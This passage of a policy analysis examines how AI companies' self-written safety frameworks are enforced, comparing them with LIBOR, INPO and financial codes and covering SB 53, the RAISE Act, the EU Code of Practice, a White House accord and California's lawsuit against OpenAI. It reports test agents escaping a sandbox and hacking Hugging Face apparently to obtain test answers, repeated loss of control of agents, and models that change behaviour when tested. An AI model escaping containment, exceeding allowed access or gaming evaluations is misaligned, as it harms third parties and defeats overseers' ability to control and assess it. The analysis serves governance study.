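The planning result fell just below the acceptable limit. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.86, above the limit. With groups this small, such a difference could easily arise by chance. The result also could not have reached the upper limit, a ratio of five, because five times 25% is more than a perfect score. However, everyone in the trial made at least one critical error, and a written plan is much easier to produce than a weapon.

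A second internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, reviewed and criticised the Red Team's report. Both teams' conclusions then went to the two people who made the decision, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They could not show that the model was safely below the threshold, so the policy required Anthropic to act as though the model had crossed it.

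Anthropic therefore had to apply its level 3 safeguards. These included software that monitors conversations and blocks help with such weapons, as well as rewards for outsiders who found ways round it. To stop thieves from copying the model, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls. One limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that a file as large as the model would take a long time to steal.

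The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also decide whether the safeguards are good enough. They must tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy, before releasing a model, but they don't need approval from either. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards and a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, with level 2 safeguards.

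This is some evidence that the framework affected Anthropic's conduct. The company accepted costly safeguards even though the result of the planning trial was below the company's own limit. But the safeguards were ready in time for the release, so the decision did not test whether Anthropic would keep its promise to pause. Anthropic had also made the security standard easier to meet that month, when it excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders on 14 May. The standard had previously excluded only the most skilled insiders working for foreign states. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision.

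### Pledges that companies made together

Developers had also begun to make joint promises. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, share information about risks and report publicly on what the models could do.

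The July commitments covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could argue that it was exempt. The September version covered any model more powerful than a company's own previous best. Neither came with penalties or a way to check compliance.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This extended the idea behind Anthropic's pause promise to much of the industry, but each company would set its own limit.

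Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's trade association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum publishes technical advice on implementing safety frameworks and helps members share tests, including a set of virology questions that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4. This work resembles ISDA's drafting of common documents more than INPO's inspections of nuclear plants.

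### What companies could show for their promises

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the commitments' own wording, and scored all 16 companies on each. They accepted only evidence published by the company itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

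| Company | Share of the 30 items with public evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

The scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. Companies averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 scored zero. There was evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic had shared non-public information with the government, but none for the other companies. But all 16 had published reports on their models' capabilities, and these reports also help to sell the models.

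The compliance condition would predict this pattern, since companies did most where doing so benefited them. But a company may keep quiet about its security because details would help thieves. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the company may still have kept its promise.

High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many earned full marks because they made no models that produce either. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents child abuse from being detected. The wording was often so vague that the two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of items, when random yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time.

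Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Responsible Care, by contrast, attracted the heavier polluters. The Forum's technical advice may have helped its members, but the commitments also fitted their business best because they were large model developers. Some other signatories did little model training of their own, so they had few weights to protect. Without a comparison group of companies that never signed, the scores can't show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour.

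Melissa Heikkilä contacted the seven original signatories for an article in *MIT Technology Review* a year after the first pledges, and all but Inflection replied. She found progress on testing and on labelling AI-generated content, but less on sharing information and on letting outsiders report faults. Wang and colleagues reached broadly similar conclusions from the published documents.

A newer paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and American regulation of medical devices, and rates developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design. One researcher made all the ratings, so others need to confirm them.

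### Who writes, interprets, checks and amends

Anthropic's own staff answer most of the questions that decide whether a code binds, much as the banks and their association did for LIBOR.

| | Anthropic's policy in May 2025 | LIBOR before 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | Anthropic, with outside advice | The banks' trade association |
| Who interprets it? | Its Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Each bank, using the association's definition |
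| Who detects a breach? | Mostly Anthropic's staff, plus a yearly outside review of procedure | A committee made up mostly of major banks |
| Who can amend it? | Anthropic's board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The banks' trade association |

Anthropic's arrangements have some checks that LIBOR lacked. Employees can report a suspected breach anonymously, and the policy protects them from retaliation. Reports normally go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, but complaints about the officer can go to the board. The yearly outside review covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgements about risk were right.

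OpenAI also keeps the decision inside the company, where a committee advises and the leadership decides. Outsiders can find it hard to learn even who does the preparedness work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

The best evidence of breaches comes from Anthropic itself. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of its policy:

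- It had finished one round of tests three days late.
- It had replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, as one reading of the text required.
- It had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability in some tests.
- In one area, it had not designed its tests to provide the sixfold safety margin.

The British Bankers' Association never published a comparable list for LIBOR. Anthropic judged that all four problems posed minimal risk, but its remedy for three of them included changing the policy. For instance, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the old schedule had pushed staff to test often rather than well. This may have been sensible, but a company that can rewrite a rule after failing to meet it is less constrained than one that needs someone else's permission.

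A developer can also amend its framework without persuading anyone else in the industry. Anthropic issued four versions of its framework between September 2023 and May 2025, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. A framework is therefore easier to improve or weaken than a shared standard like LIBOR.

### When the measurement itself is uncertain

The comparison with LIBOR is limited in an important way because nobody has an equally settled method for measuring whether an AI model is dangerous. Even when a bank could choose from several plausible rates, those rates came from a real market, and an investigator could compare the bank's submission with its trades and messages. By contrast, Anthropic in 2023 called the testing of dangerous abilities in AI models a "nascent area of research" and acknowledged that no test could establish the upper limit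 of what a model can do. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out.

Developers have good reasons to revise their frameworks. Anthropic found that it could not reliably predict how far a model was from a threshold, so the sixfold safety margin implied more precision than the science allowed. Models can also become too capable for a test to be useful. On the virology questions that developers shared through the Frontier Model Forum, human experts averaged 22.1%, and Anthropic used that score as its threshold. Its previous model had already exceeded that score, so the test was little help in judging whether Claude Opus 4 was more dangerous. A developer that fixed its tests in 2023 would soon have been relying on poor evidence.

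A company can use the same uncertainty as an excuse to weaken its promises. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a requirement to make a convincing case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It also replaced many specific safeguards with broader goals. Both changes let it use better methods as they appeared, but made it harder for an outsider to identify a clear breach.

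In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its promise to define each new safety level before building models that needed the one below. Two months later it applied level 3 safeguards for the first time. Under the original policy, it would have had to define level 4 by then. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels. The March revision also added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. An outsider can't tell from the text alone whether Anthropic dropped the promise because it had learned something or because keeping it was inconvenient.

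The timing and direction of a change are better clues. The May 2025 change to the security standard deserves suspicion because it came just before Anthropic had to meet that standard. The decision on Claude Opus 4 is more reassuring because Anthropic chose the more expensive safeguards when the result was unclear. Williams and Freund note that the policy gave Anthropic a reason to do the opposite, since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger costly measures or even a pause.

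Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that governments begin with broad principles, have regulators and other outsiders closely oversee how developers apply them, and add more specific rules as knowledge improves. This approach is meant to keep rules flexible without leaving companies to judge themselves. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety methods but have incentives that differ from the public interest. If so, the unsettled science is a good reason to let developers propose the tests, but not to let them alone decide whether they have passed.

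INPO could provide this kind of outside judgement because other utilities lent it people who knew how to run a reactor. Anthropic has argued that AI has no well-established organisations that can carry out broad outside reviews. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could do more to help create them.

Some recent AI models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which would make them difficult for even expert reviewers to assess. LIBOR's investigators did not face this difficulty. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that full access to a model and its training records does not solve the problem. A developer could therefore report its test results honestly and still be wrong about what its model can do.

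## Laws, signatures and auditors behind the AI frameworks, July 2025 to December 2026

At first, no law specifically required AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. California and New York then passed laws requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the European Union began to enforce safety duties of its own. The White House chose voluntary promises instead, and in November 2026 California sued OpenAI under much older laws. Developers still write most of the rules themselves, so these measures do more to hold companies to their promises than to strengthen those promises.

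### California makes developers follow their own rules

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, in the words of the bill's digest on CalMatters. It must also comply with that framework and may not mislead people about whether it has.

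The framework must address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The company must explain its capability thresholds and safeguards, but it chooses them itself. Earlier proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI systems, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, but SB 53 requires neither.

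A company can also rewrite its framework without anyone's approval. It must review the document every year and, after a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California law prohibits a developer from breaking the commitments in its framework, but a developer that expects to miss one can lower the requirement first and comply with the new text. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, who thought the law required companies to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

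Anthropic supported the bill, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and several other trade groups wanted amendments, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law added little to Anthropic's costs because the company had had a public framework since 2023, and it also required rivals to publish one when they might have saved money by going without.

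### What developers have to report

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and the law protects employees who report concerns, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) explains.

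SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) found a flaw in the one service that connected their isolated test environment to the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, because the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations of this kind.

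Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. As in the swap market, the victim detected the problem. But if an AI system steals data quietly or helps someone make a weapon, there might be no victim able to trace the harm to a developer.

### An argument over one phrase

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

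OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It also said it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on indirect ones. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

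The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. If it took such a case to court, a judge would decide what the framework meant, as English judges did with ISDA's contract in *Lomas*. Until then, a developer can act on its own reading. Companies could also respond to the risk of lawsuits by writing vaguer frameworks, which are harder to violate.

### New York adds a supervisor

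New York's RAISE Act will apply to much the same companies from 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to replace the ban with duties modelled on California's and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

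New York will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It is also creating a standing office to oversee developers and their frameworks within its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks. But companies can still change their frameworks if they publish the new text with reasons, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the fines.

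Developers would prefer one national set of rules to fifty state ones. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls this approach "reverse federalism". If Congress copied SB 53 as it stands, companies nationwide would have to follow a framework, but they would still decide its contents.

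### The EU gives a signature some legal use

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to developers of general-purpose models whether or not they sign anything. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. *Beyond Training* points out that thresholds of this kind can miss a smaller model that its developer makes more capable by using more computing power for each answer, because that computing does not count as training.

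The Act does not explain in detail how to meet these duties, so in July 2025 the European Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety chapter must write its own safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

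Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the Act required.

Signing gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act. The AI Office checks mainly whether signatories follow the Code, and it can consider their commitments when it sets a fine. It also promised to treat early signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not carried out every commitment in the first year. A company that does not sign must justify its own methods and can expect more requests for information.

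The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The difference from a currency dealer's Statement of Commitment lies mostly in what happens after signing.

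| | FX Global Code | EU Code of Practice, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm does | Publishes a short Statement | Signs, then sends its framework and reports on its models to the AI Office |
| Who can check | Clients, from their own trading records | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
| What refusal changes | Possibly the firm's standing with clients | How the firm must prove that it obeys the Act |
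| Penalty for ignoring it | None under the Code | Fines for breaching the Act's underlying duties |

Unlike a currency dealer that signs a Statement, an AI developer that signs the EU Code gives a regulator a document to hold it to, so its signature is somewhat more informative. Meta's refusal to sign is weak evidence about how safe its models are, because Meta must obey the Act anyway and may prefer to argue its case without the Code. The arrangement resembles Britain's recognition of the FX Global Code as a guide to proper conduct, but the EU Code also has a direct supervisor.

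The Code's weakness is that signatories still decide, at least initially, what level of risk is acceptable. *Beyond Training* cites a critic who argues that the Act hands important decisions about defining risk to private companies. The AI Office can challenge those decisions, but it needs staff who understand the models well enough. By December 2026 it had held its powers for only four months.

### What the fines are worth

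SB 53 carries civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to BillTrack50's summary. The table compares the maximum fines with the revenue of two developers, one that only just falls under the American laws and one that takes in $50 billion a year.

| Maximum fine | As a share of $500 million | As a share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million | 0.2%, or 17.5 hours of revenue | 0.002%, or about 10 minutes |
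| New York, repeat violation: $3 million | 0.6%, or 2.2 days | 0.006%, or about half an hour |
| EU: 3% of revenue or €15 million | At least 3%, or 11 days | 3%, or 11 days |

Suppose the larger developer had to delay a model for a week to finish a promised safety test, and the delay cost it just 1% of that week's revenue, or nearly $10 million. Even if California were certain to catch the developer breaking its promise, a single fine of $1 million would be too small to make the delay worthwhile. The maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, so a 1% chance of paying it would outweigh the loss from waiting.

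The American laws can still affect a company that would ignore the fine. An investigation takes up executives' time and can expose internal documents, and a finding that a developer lied about safety might drive customers away. A court could also count several violations, which could raise the total fine. But the state penalties alone are too small to make a large developer comply when a release is valuable.

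### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026 carries no stated penalties. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The two-page document sets out four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

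1. Internal controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. Companies should also make sure that models don't hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these groups and make sure that problems are dealt with.

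The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the White House published a timetable after its AI task force met the companies. Its list includes SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI. Stan sets out the deadlines.

| What each company should have | Due |
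|---|---|
| A safety-monitoring team of its own staff | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic company standards for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by a committee of independent directors (target only) | 31 January 2027 |

The companies can meet every December deadline by hiring people and announcing a plan. They have no deadline for the auditors to finish their work and have promised only to "aim" for the board meeting.

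Supporters can point out that the accord asks for outside audits and board oversight, which SB 53 does not require. It also covers six companies at once, so none has to pay for an audit while the other five avoid it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute called the voluntary accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though he thought it left questions unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

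Trump expected the companies to enforce the accord themselves. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he said, predicting that they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Nuclear operators policed each other for much the same reason, but they gave INPO the right to inspect their plants, while none of the accord's four layers lets one developer examine another. The six also compete for customers in a way that regulated utilities did not, and other large developers, such as Microsoft and Amazon, have not signed.

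Trump's argument depends on careless companies losing business. That may happen when a developer's own customers are harmed. The argument is less convincing when strangers are harmed, since Armour and colleagues found that British financial firms suffered no significant loss of reputation when they wronged people they did not trade with.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

The accord calls for an independent assessment but does not define independence or the qualifications an assessor needs. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree to a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Customers could then mistake a limited report for a general endorsement.

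Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI audits, and would probably gain from rules that favoured accredited auditors. Her criticism is still sound, because anyone can see that the accord lacks a definition. Her proposed remedies deserve more caution, because a rule that required accreditation could exclude small research groups that understand the models better than a large auditor does. Auditing firms know how to test a company's controls and document conflicts of interest, while technical evaluators are skilled at bringing out a model's dangerous abilities. Desai accepts that neither kind of experience automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

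Who chooses and pays the auditor matters at least as much. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with factories in Gujarat, India. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a second group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less. Under the accord, each developer hires its own auditor.

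The other difficulty is access, because an auditor would have to try to defeat a developer's monitoring to know whether it works. A conventional auditor might read a company's policies, interview staff and confirm that monitoring software is running, but that would reveal little about whether an AI agent could evade the software. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them.

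An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, with access much like an employee's. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly bases its own inspectors at each nuclear plant, but those inspectors work for the government, and a plant can't remove them for writing a critical report. A developer that invites an evaluator can usually set the terms, limit what the evaluator publishes and decline to invite the same group again.

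An audit that goes only to the company and its board adds expertise but no penalty, so the accord would be stronger if someone other than the developer approved the auditors and saw their full reports. INPO's findings were also confidential, but insurers and, in serious cases, the regulator could act on them.

### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the state's investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

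The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. Meanwhile, OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure conditions.

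The state sued under two general laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community. The complaint's title page does not list SB 53 among the legal grounds. In the opening paragraphs, the state accuses OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies" but does not name the Preparedness Framework. The state mainly alleges unsafe conduct and misleading assurances in this introduction, and uses the alleged policy violations as support.

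The Financial Conduct Authority used the old currency codes against Citibank in a similar way. A regulator can cite a company's own rules to show what the company knew and what it told others, even if breaking those rules is not itself an offence. A developer's promise outside its official framework, such as a blog post about secure testing, can therefore also create legal risk.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a system for identifying agents that depart from its instructions (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI has said the incident did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its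 services. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The allegations have yet to be tested in court, and OpenAI could still have handled the problem badly even if all developers face it.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. He is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together. California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a violation. If a million customers received one, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

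A court order could matter more than the initial penalty. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users, and Facebook accepted an order to stop. The regulator later concluded that Facebook had violated the order and obtained a $5 billion penalty in 2019. If California won an order requiring secure testing, OpenAI could no longer avoid the requirement by rewriting its framework.

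OpenAI had already accepted some binding duties in 2025, when it needed Bonta's approval to restructure. The agreement he signed required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a POLITICO report. A state can make a voluntary safeguard a condition of getting something a developer needs, much as dealers' customers had to accept a protocol to keep trading.

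### Promises to investors

A developer that sells shares to the public takes on a further risk when it describes its safety practices. It must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if that document contained a false statement or misleading omission about something important to investors. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares may also have to pay unless they can show they took reasonable care.

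Suppose a developer writes in its filing that it completes certain safety tests before every release, and sells 100 million shares at $50. If it had been skipping the tests, and the shares fell to $40 when this became known, investors could claim up to $10 a share, or $1 billion. The company could reduce that sum by proving that part of the fall had another cause. The claim would still be far larger than a fine under SB 53.

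The wording decides whether such a claim can succeed. In 2017 a federal appeals court in California rejected a lawsuit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken its ethics code. The court held that the code described the company's hopes and did not promise that everyone obeyed it. In 2021 the same court let part of a case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, go ahead. Alphabet had warned investors that security problems might occur when, according to the shareholders, it already knew of a serious one.

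A company's claim that it "tests every model before release" is therefore easier to enforce than a claim that it "is committed to safety". Warning that agents could escape would also be risky for a company that knew they already had. Lawyers will advise developers to describe their frameworks cautiously, so the filings may promise less than the companies' websites do.

Investors' lawsuits also compensate shareholders for paying too much for their shares, rather than protecting everyone AI might harm. A company can avoid liability to shareholders by disclosing a danger without reducing it. Anthropic warned in its amended filing of 10 November 2026 that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too great for the entire insurance industry to cover, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). An investor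 who has read that warning can hardly complain of being misled about the danger, but everyone else is still exposed to it.

### The people with no contract

Swap dealers can enforce their own contracts, but most of the people an AI disaster would harm have no contract with the developer. They have no right to demand that it follow its framework, and they may learn of a breach only after the harm is done. Hugging Face could see the attack on its own computers, but victims of an epidemic might never find out that a model had helped cause it.

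Strangers can sue for injuries caused by a company's negligence, and they could use its framework as evidence of precautions it knew it should take. But these lawsuits usually come after the damage, and a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and its developer has $20 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $200 million. Even if it were certain to be held liable, the developer would have no financial reason to spend $500 million to remove the risk, although the public would be better off if it did. Insurance could close part of this gap for smaller accidents, but not for the catastrophes Anthropic described.

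On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to halt development of new models before they cause harm, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The groups rely on the same Unfair Competition Law as the attorney general. But since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the conduct they challenge, which is difficult when the main harm lies in the future.

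The attorney general does not have to show such a loss, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets members of the public sue for its fines. Officials must therefore enforce the rules for the public, but unlike a trading partner enforcing its own swap contract, they don't immediately know when a breach occurs. In late 2025 Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce California's new laws, according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. A year later his office was still complaining that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

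## What AI developers promise when rivals promise less, February to December 2026

California can now hold a developer to its published safety framework, but the developer still decides how much to promise. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic used that freedom to rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy. It kept its existing safeguards but turned many of its stricter promises about future models into recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that one company could not carry them out alone. The best test of that argument so far came in November, when Anthropic delayed training its next model without waiting for its rivals.

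### What version 3.0 keeps and what it drops

In earlier versions, Anthropic implied that it would stop training or releasing models if it could not keep their risks acceptable. Version 3.0 drops that language and separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks every frontier developer should take. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

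| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do regardless | What it recommends to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps people with basic scientific training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its level 3 safeguards or better ones | Make a strong case that neither users nor thieves of the model become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model helps expert teams to make new and far worse weapons | Apply safeguards of at least the same strength to more uses, and advise governments | Make the same case to a higher standard, probably with security that can resist states |
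| AI systems with wide access could commit sabotage | Publish what the systems can do and how it monitors them | Make a strong case that they won't |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up research | Start ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and test its models' alignment | Make a strong case that states, company insiders and the models themselves won't cause a catastrophe |

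Anthropic expects to meet the recommended standard for known weapons and for sabotage but does not guarantee it. The gap between its commitments and the recommended standard is widest for automated research. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to list security against state-level thieves among its own future commitments and now includes it only in the recommendations.

Anthropic also removed a lower research threshold, for models that could do the work of one of its entry-level researchers. If a model had crossed it, the company would have had to make a full case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. On 10 February, two weeks before the removal, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but conceded that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to be confident. The timing looks bad, although Anthropic was already publishing reports on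 the risk of sabotage by its models, and the new policy requires it to do so regularly.

These Risk Reports are due every three to six months. Anthropic must use them to judge the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and to explain why the benefits justify that danger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve each report. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too.

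A second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists dated goals that Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. One goal was for Anthropic, by 1 January 2027, to be at least as good at finding ways round its own weapons filters as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic marked this goal complete on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with reward programmes it had run between April and September (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). Outsiders can understand this goal, but Anthropic chose the test and assessed its own performance on it.

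Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July:

- Version 3.1 (2 April) clarified the research threshold and stated that Anthropic remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it.
- Version 3.2 (29 April) let the Trust approve the outside reviewers of Risk Reports and request reviews.
- Version 3.3 (26 May) redefined the threshold for new weapons. A model now has to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, which reads like a higher bar than "significantly help".
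- Version 3.4 (8 July), the one in force during the events of November, redefined the research threshold again. It also let Anthropic show fully unredacted Risk Reports to as few as 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

The Trust's new powers strengthen outside oversight, while the smaller readership leaves fewer employees able to object to a report.

### Promises that depend on rivals

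Anthropic sets out in an appendix how it will respond to its competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also has a clause on rivals, and Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 has a looser one.

| Company | If this happens | The company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | It delays until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
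| Anthropic | It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that case | It matches or exceeds their safeguards, and delays if necessary |
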